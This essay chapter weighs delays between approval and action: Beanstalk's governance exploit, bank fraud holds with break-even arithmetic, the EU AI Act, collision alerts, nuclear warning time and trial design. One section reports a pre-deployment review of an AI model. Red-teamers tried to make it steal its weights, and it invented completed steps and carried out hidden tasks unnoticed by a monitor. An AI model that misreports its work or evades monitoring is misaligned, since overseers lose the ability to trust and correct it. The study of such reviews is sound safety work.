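Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay close to one dollar, lost about $182 million in April 2022. Under its emergency rules, a proposal could take effect immediately once it was a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. An attacker published a proposal that would hand over the project's funds. A day later, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed enough money to control the vote, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. The attacker kept less than half of the $182 million, and much of the rest went toward repaying the loan and its costs.

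The malicious proposal had been public for a day and nobody stopped it. This is good evidence that publishing a proposal and waiting is not enough to protect anyone. Perhaps nobody read it closely, or those who did missed the danger. The rule set only a minimum age for proposals and did not require anybody to examine them.

Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the vote, however, so it is not a fair test of timelocks. Execution came immediately after approval, so nobody had time to react once the attacker had won. A two-day delay after the vote would have given users a much clearer warning, because a proposal that suddenly receives two-thirds of the votes is harder to overlook than one with hardly any. Somebody would still have had to notice, and users would have needed a way to cancel the change or withdraw their money.

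### A day's review of a new AI model

According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, the model appeared much more capable than earlier ones during training. Anthropic feared that it might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it arranged a 24-hour review before making a new model widely available to its staff.

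During those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of internal tools where it could act on its own. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen short assessments in parallel. One replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to the model. In another, security experts tried to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

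The separate assessments resemble the mediating assessments protocol. The default was apparently to refuse, since the model was kept out of the internal tools until the leaders had reviewed the recommendation. The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's. But it found that the model sometimes invented steps it had not completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden tasks without a monitor noticing. The team recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

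Anthropic reports that the review missed the most concerning behaviour. Staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model, and Anthropic changed its training in response. Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour partly because it was rare and tended to appear in long tasks, which the automated tests could not imitate well. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant problems.

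Another reason was the holding action itself, because a small testing group could do less harm with the model but also used it in fewer ways than the whole company would. The bank doesn't face this conflict, because the solicitor can confirm the account number while the money is on hold. Some important facts about a new AI model emerge only when people use it. A longer review would have helped with the rare cases but would not have removed this problem, so monitoring after the review was very important.

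It is hard to say what the review achieved. It approved the deployment, which would presumably have gone ahead without it, perhaps a day sooner. But a check can be worth having even if it usually ends in approval, and this one was meant to catch only the most acute dangers. Anthropic plans to repeat the review, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

### What European law asks of the overseer

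Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in education, policing and asylum. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

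None of this requires a minimum time for a decision. The closest requirement to independent judgement is a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider has the duty to promote awareness of automation bias, while the organisation using the system controls the overseers' workload and training. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making them aware of automation bias. They also fear that providers will treat displaying a notice as enough to meet their own duty, and the earlier results with repeated warnings suggest that a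 notice might do little.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation therefore has to check the current text for the date that applies to its type of system. The British bank is outside the EU. Even if it were inside, Article 14 would probably not apply to its software, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

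A regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had affected a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the recorded times of an overseer's decisions for signs of inattention. Forty approvals in two minutes, for example, would be hard to defend. But a compulsory delay of, say, an hour would spoil this evidence, because every approval would come an hour after the flag, whether or not the overseer had opened the file. An organisation that adds a wait would have to record what the overseer read, whom she contacted and what she wrote before she could approve the action.

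## How long should the wait be, and when does it do harm?

The British bank could hold the £40,000 payment for ten minutes or four days. A hold is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it causes, which the bank can judge from a few estimates.

### A break-even test

The comparison uses these quantities for a typical flagged action:

- **q** is the chance that the flag is right.
- **L** is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
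- **m₀** is the miss rate without a gap, and **mₜ** is the miss rate with a gap of t hours.
- **c** is the cost of each hour's delay, whether or not the action is harmful.
- **h** is the further harm that occurs each hour in a real case while the decision is pending.

Without a gap, misses cost qLm₀ per flag on average. With a gap they cost qLmₜ, but the delay adds ct, and continuing harm in the real cases adds an average of qht. If the approver wrongly refuses as many harmless actions as before, the gap pays when:

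qL(m₀ − mₜ) > ct + qht

Suppose that one flag in ten is right, a missed fraud costs £40,000, an hour's delay costs £200, and the employee misses 60% of frauds when there is no gap. These figures are invented. The table compares three ways of using a one-hour gap.

| During the hour | Miss rate | Further harm per hour in a real case | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee calls the customer | 30% | £0 | £1,200 | £200 |
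| Employee only waits | 58% | £0 | £80 | £200 |
| Employee calls, but the fraudster can still use the account | 30% | £20,000 | £1,200 | £2,200 |

The call saves six times what it costs, while waiting without calling loses £120 per flag. In the third row, the fraudster also has the customer's passwords and is taking money out by other routes. One flag in ten is real, so the expected extra harm is £2,000. The bank should therefore freeze the account before calling. A freeze also stops an honest customer from paying her rent, which raises the cost of delay, but the delay would still save money if that cost stayed below £1,200 an hour.

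On the same figures, an hour's wait has to lower the miss rate by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile, because it costs £200, which is 5% of qL (£4,000). If a call halves the miss rate, an hour's wait is worth its cost only when at least one flag in 60 is right. A bank whose flags are right less often than that should improve them before it delays any payments.

A gap can also change how often the approver refuses harmless actions. Let R be the loss from such a refusal, and let r₀ and rₜ be the shares of harmless actions that she refuses without and with the gap. The full test is then:

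qL(m₀ − mₜ) + (1 − q)R(r₀ − rₜ) > ct + qht

With R at £6,000, as in the earlier example, this term can reverse the result. Suppose a frightened employee wrongly refuses 20% of genuine payments if she decides immediately, but only 10% if she waits an hour. That reduction is worth £540 per flag, so even the empty wait gains £620, enough to cover its cost. If waiting instead makes her more suspicious, and her wrongful refusals rise from 10% to 20%, the gain from the call falls from £1,200 to £660.

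### When to stop waiting

The employee can't always reach the customer within an hour. Suppose she has a 50% chance of getting through each hour, and the miss rate stays at 60% until she does. The bank could hold every payment for a fixed time or end the hold as soon as the customer answers. The table shows the average net benefit per flag, assuming for simplicity that answers come at the end of an hour.

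| Longest wait | Fixed wait | Wait ends when the customer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £400 | £400 |
| 2 hours | £500 | £600 |
| 3 hours | £450 | £700 |
| 4 hours | £325 | £750 |

A fixed wait is best at two hours, because most customers gain nothing from waiting longer. If the wait can end as soon as the customer answers, a longer limit is better, because only customers who haven't answered wait longer. The British rules work this way, with a four-day limit.

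Waiting another hour is worth the £200 it costs as long as the chance of an answer in that hour is above one in six. That chance will probably fall, because somebody who has ignored three calls is less likely to pick up the fourth. Her silence may also be a sign of fraud, as explained earlier, in which case the bank might do better to refuse the payment than to keep waiting.

### A longer queue with the same two minutes

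A delay postpones the decision without giving the employee more time to work on the case. Suppose a bank's software flags 30 payments an hour and one employee reviews them all, so she has two minutes for each. If the bank holds every flagged payment for four hours, 120 payments will be open at any moment. But 30 holds will still end every hour, so she will still have two minutes per payment. If she reads each file when it arrives and again before deciding, she will have one minute per reading.

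Holding payments helps when flags come in bursts. If 120 flags arrive between nine and eleven and none between eleven and one, an employee who has to decide immediately gets one minute for each. A four-hour hold lets her spread the same work over all four hours and spend two minutes on each.

A delay can't make up for a permanent shortage of staff. If an employee needs three minutes to review each held payment properly and 30 arrive each hour, she can finish only 20 of them. Her backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Once the holds begin to expire, a third of the payments will go through or fail by default.

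The shortage also affects which payments the bank should hold. Suppose a colleague calls customers and each call takes ten minutes, so he can make six an hour. With the figures from the first table, holding a payment brings a net benefit of £1,000 if he calls the customer and a net loss of £120 if he doesn't. Holding all 30 payments would bring £3,120 an hour, whereas holding only six would bring £6,000. The bank should choose the six where a call is likely to prevent the most loss, which are usually large payments with a high chance of fraud.

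### Collision alerts and cardiac arrest

Some flags, unlike those on a held payment, are raised about harm that will occur unless somebody acts. In these cases h is so large that any wait long enough to be useful would do more harm than it prevents.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, typically gives a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before another aircraft would be at its closest. If the danger persists, it gives a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. Pilots should start to respond within five seconds. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow the instruction even if air traffic control has told them to do something else. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance that a delayed response could greatly reduce or eliminate the protection.

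Suppose that, 25 seconds before an aircraft in level flight comes closest to another, its pilot is instructed to descend. If the pilot responds after five seconds at the standard rate, the aircraft will be about 460 feet lower when the two pass. If the pilot thinks for another ten seconds first, it will be only about 210 feet lower.

Pilots have reason to doubt some of these instructions, because in Europe more than two-thirds come when the aircraft are still as far apart as air traffic control requires. But a pilot can't tell at the time which ones are unnecessary, and following one usually requires little more than a brief change of height. The first advisory gives pilots some time to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre because of that advisory alone. Aviation authorities have already weighed whether pilots should follow the instructions, so the pilot doesn't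 have to do so in the last 25 seconds.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 resolution advisories, which are collision-avoidance instructions to pilots, from a year of European radar data. Pilots responded incorrectly to a substantial number of them, and for some types of instruction only about a third of responses were correct. Aircraft whose pilots followed the instruction correctly passed at a greater vertical distance.

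With five seconds to react and about three to change speed, even a perfect pilot may not reach the required rate within eight seconds. To avoid counting a normal reaction as disobedience, the researchers also checked after 12 and 16 seconds. Responses to some instructions looked better with the extra time, but pilots often failed to correctly follow instructions to climb or descend, however long the alert lasted. The researchers did not study why, so we can't tell how many pilots were hesitating and how many had decided to disobey.

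Cardiac arrest is less sudden, but minutes still matter. In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024) studied 3,723 Dutch patients who collapsed outside hospital with a heart rhythm that an electric shock can stop. The first shock stopped the rhythm in 93% of patients who got it within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% lower chance of leaving hospital alive. About half of the patients survived, so if the delay causes the difference, a one-minute pause for reflection would lead to about three more deaths per 100 patients.

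This study is observational, so patients who waited longer may differ in other ways. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, location and whether anyone gave chest compressions, among other things. Even if the true effect were half as large, a pause would have to prevent many mistaken shocks to be worthwhile.

When a pause does this much harm, designers can reduce the approver's job or remove it. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes *automated* defibrillators, which read the heart rhythm and advise a shock that a person has to deliver, from *automatic* ones, which deliver the shock themselves. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* cites hospital records, now rather old, in which more than 30% of patients waited over two minutes for a shock. An automatic machine could avoid that delay for patients already attached to it,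 but no one would check its reading of the rhythm before it delivered the shock.

### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

A warning of nuclear attack is the hardest case, because both a hasty decision and a late one could be catastrophic. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, calculates that Russian land-based missiles could reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. The American launch process takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes, and warning crews need part of this time to identify and report the attack before the president can decide.

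In 1979 somebody caused a false alarm by loading a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the live American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, note that staff identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential launch decision. Analysts now have to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

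A Soviet false alarm came closer to reaching the country's leaders. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported an American missile launch, and soon afterwards five. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his commander that the system was wrong. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided this in less than five minutes, and an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

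Petrov had very little time, though people often tell this story as an argument for giving humans time to reflect. In an Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Ground radar, which he trusted more, had not confirmed a launch. This was weak evidence at first, because the radar could detect missiles only well after they had taken off. He was about 50% sure, and an equally careful officer might have reported a real attack.

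Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, argued in the same Associated Press report that Petrov's decision mattered less than people think, because Soviet leaders would have waited for radar data before retaliating. If he is right, the main protection was waiting for that specific information, and it would have worked whatever Petrov said. Nobody can test that claim, and Petrov's report may still have kept his superiors calmer while they waited.

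Some critics of current policy want to take land-based missiles off alert, so that crews could no longer launch them within minutes. A Hudson Institute paper attributes the strongest argument for this to Bruce Blair and Scott Sagan. They think the command system is so complicated, and its parts so closely linked, that errors are bound to occur, especially in the short time between a warning and the launch deadline.

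Hustus (2015), in *Keeping ICBMs “On Alert” Enhances Presidential Decision-Making*, replies that such a change would add time in the wrong place, because the president would have no more time to decide and the missiles would take longer to launch after the order. He is right that the added time comes between approval and execution. But the president could still use that time to cancel an order if radar showed the warning to be false. And if the missiles couldn't launch before the attack arrived, there would be no reason to decide before then. Hustus answers that this takes away an option without creating time.

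His main objection is that a longer delay could encourage an attack. An attacker who knows that American missiles can launch within minutes can't count on destroying them on the ground, and so has less reason to attack. In the break-even test, a longer delay could therefore raise q, the chance that a warning is real. A government can't rule this out, whereas a bank can usually assume that holding payments won't make fraud more common.

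In a study requested by Congress, Chambers and colleagues weigh the risk of launching because of a false or misunderstood warning against the risk of failing to launch in time when launching would have helped. They recommend keeping the option to launch quickly, but reducing the pressure to use it. Advisers should rehearse their roles, and the government should improve its early warning. The missiles and communications should be able to survive an attack, so that a president who waits loses less. Missile submarines at sea already provide much of this protection.

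These measures seem the most useful part of the debate because they reduce the harm from waiting without announcing a fixed delay to an enemy. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. If that shortened the assessment, the president would have more of the 30 minutes to decide. Whether the missiles should stay on alert is harder to settle, because it depends on the chance of a mistaken launch and on how much the alert deters an attack, and there is no good data on either.

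### Opponents who know about the delay

A fraudster can also plan around a delay. If he knows that the bank releases undecided payments after four days, he only has to keep the customer away from the phone until then. If he knows that one employee reviews all the flags, he can send 30 suspicious small payments in the same hour as the large one. That cuts her time for each payment from two minutes to one, even though the bank's hold is as long as before.

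A fraudster can avoid the flag. If the bank holds only payments above £10,000, he can ask the customer to send £40,000 in five parts. The bank would then see a lower loss among held payments, although the fraud had only shifted to payments it doesn't hold. The bank should add up related payments before applying the threshold, and check whether more payments now fall just below it.

A known delay can also deter fraudsters, because every hour gives the customer another chance to mention the payment to somebody. Fraudsters may therefore prefer a bank that pays immediately. This protects the bank that holds payments but may only move the losses to its competitors, which a study of one bank would not show.

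Varying the length of the hold makes it harder for a fraudster to plan, but also harder for an honest buyer to arrange a completion date. Ending the hold when somebody has completed a check is usually better, because the fraudster then gains nothing by waiting. But this gives anyone who wants to block a payment a reason to obstruct the check, so the bank still needs a deadline and a sensible default if the check isn't finished by then.

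### Approvals that go stale

An approval is based on the facts at the time, and the longer the gap before execution, the more likely those facts are to change. Suppose the employee approves a payment at ten and the money is due to leave at four. At noon, the solicitor's firm reports that someone has broken into its email. The bank would be wrong to send the money after that, even though the approval was reasonable when the employee gave it.

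Collision alerts become outdated much faster. In the European radar data, 169 of the initial instructions, roughly one in seven, changed during the encounter. They became stronger or weaker, or reversed between climb and descend. A pilot who paused to consider the first instruction could carry it out after it had become dangerous. When an instruction reverses or strengthens, the pilot has only two and a half seconds to start responding.

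Computer security specialists call this problem *time of check to time of use*. Suppose an AI agent asks for permission to delete a folder of old files, and the user approves the deletion for that evening. In the afternoon, a colleague saves the only copy of a contract in the folder. If the permission covers whatever the folder contains when the deletion runs, the agent will delete the contract with the user's approval.

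If there is a 2% chance each hour that an important fact changes, about 11% of approvals will be out of date after six hours and 38% after 24. A designer can reduce this danger by tying the approval to the exact files, amount or account that the person saw, and having the software check for changes just before it acts. If something important has changed, the person should decide again. A time limit on the approval helps with changes that the software can't detect.

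If people were asked to approve an action again after every small change, they would start to approve out of habit. The approver could instead name the facts that her decision depends on, and be asked again only if one of them changes. For the £40,000 payment, these might be the account number, the amount and the solicitor's confirmation. She wouldn't need to decide again if only the spelling of the street name changed.

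### How to measure a gap

The bank can estimate most of the quantities in the break-even test from its records, but not how the gap affects the miss rate. If it introduces a hold in March and losses fall in April, the cause may instead be a change in fraudsters' methods or an improvement in the software. The bank can separate the effect of the hold from these other causes by randomly assigning flagged payments to different treatments.

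Four groups would be more informative than two: one with an immediate decision, one with an hour's wait, one with a call but no required wait, and one with both the wait and the call. The bank could then separate the effect of time from the effect of the call, which many of the studies described earlier could not do. It should also count every payment in its assigned group, including those that somebody released early or sent around the hold, because leaving them out could make a delay that people often bypass look better than it is.

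It may be better to assign whole employees or days to each group than single payments. An employee who learns a useful question during a call may ask it about the next payment, even if that payment belongs to the group without calls. This would make the groups look more alike than they are. Assigning whole days does require a longer trial.

The size of the trial depends on how small an effect the bank needs to detect. The table assumes that individual payments are randomly assigned to two groups, with 240 flags a day, one real fraud in every ten flags, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold.

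| Change in miss rate | Real frauds needed per group | Flags needed in total | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42 | 840 | 4 |
| 60% to 55% | about 1,530 | about 31,000 | about 130 |
| 60% to 58% | about 9,500 | about 190,000 | about 790 |

The bank should plan for the middle row because it is the break-even effect from the earlier example. If a four-day trial found no difference, the bank would learn almost nothing about an effect of that size. The bank also has to find out which of the released payments were fraudulent, and victims may take months to report the fraud.

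*Planted test cases* avoid that wait. The bank adds invented payments to the queue, some fraudulent and some genuine but unusual, and ensures that no money can leave. Because it knows which are fraudulent, it can measure both missed fraud and wrongful refusals within days. The genuine cases are essential because an employee who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

But planted frauds can make the employee look better than she is, because people find targets more easily when targets are common, as in the mock baggage screening described earlier. If one real flag in 1,000 is a fraud and the bank plants one in every 20, the bank changes the job it is trying to measure. It should plant cases sparingly and collect results over a longer period. It should also make sure employees can't recognise the planted cases, as they might if every invented customer had the same postcode.

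The bank could also measure how often people change their minds, by asking some employees for a provisional answer before the wait and comparing it with their final one. A high number of reversals doesn't prove that the wait works, since some will be from right to wrong. If 12 answers improve and 10 get worse, there are 22 reversals but only two more correct decisions. The bank should also ask some employees for a second answer immediately, because people may change their minds merely from being asked twice. And it should ask other employees only once, because people can be reluctant to change an answer that has been recorded.

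Finally, the bank should measure how long employees spend working on a case separately from how long the case stays open. Su and colleagues' writing experiment showed that some people do nothing during a wait. Completed calls, notes about particular facts and requests for documents are better evidence of work than an open file. But if the bank sets targets for these, employees may make pointless calls to meet them, so it should compare the activity with results on planted cases.
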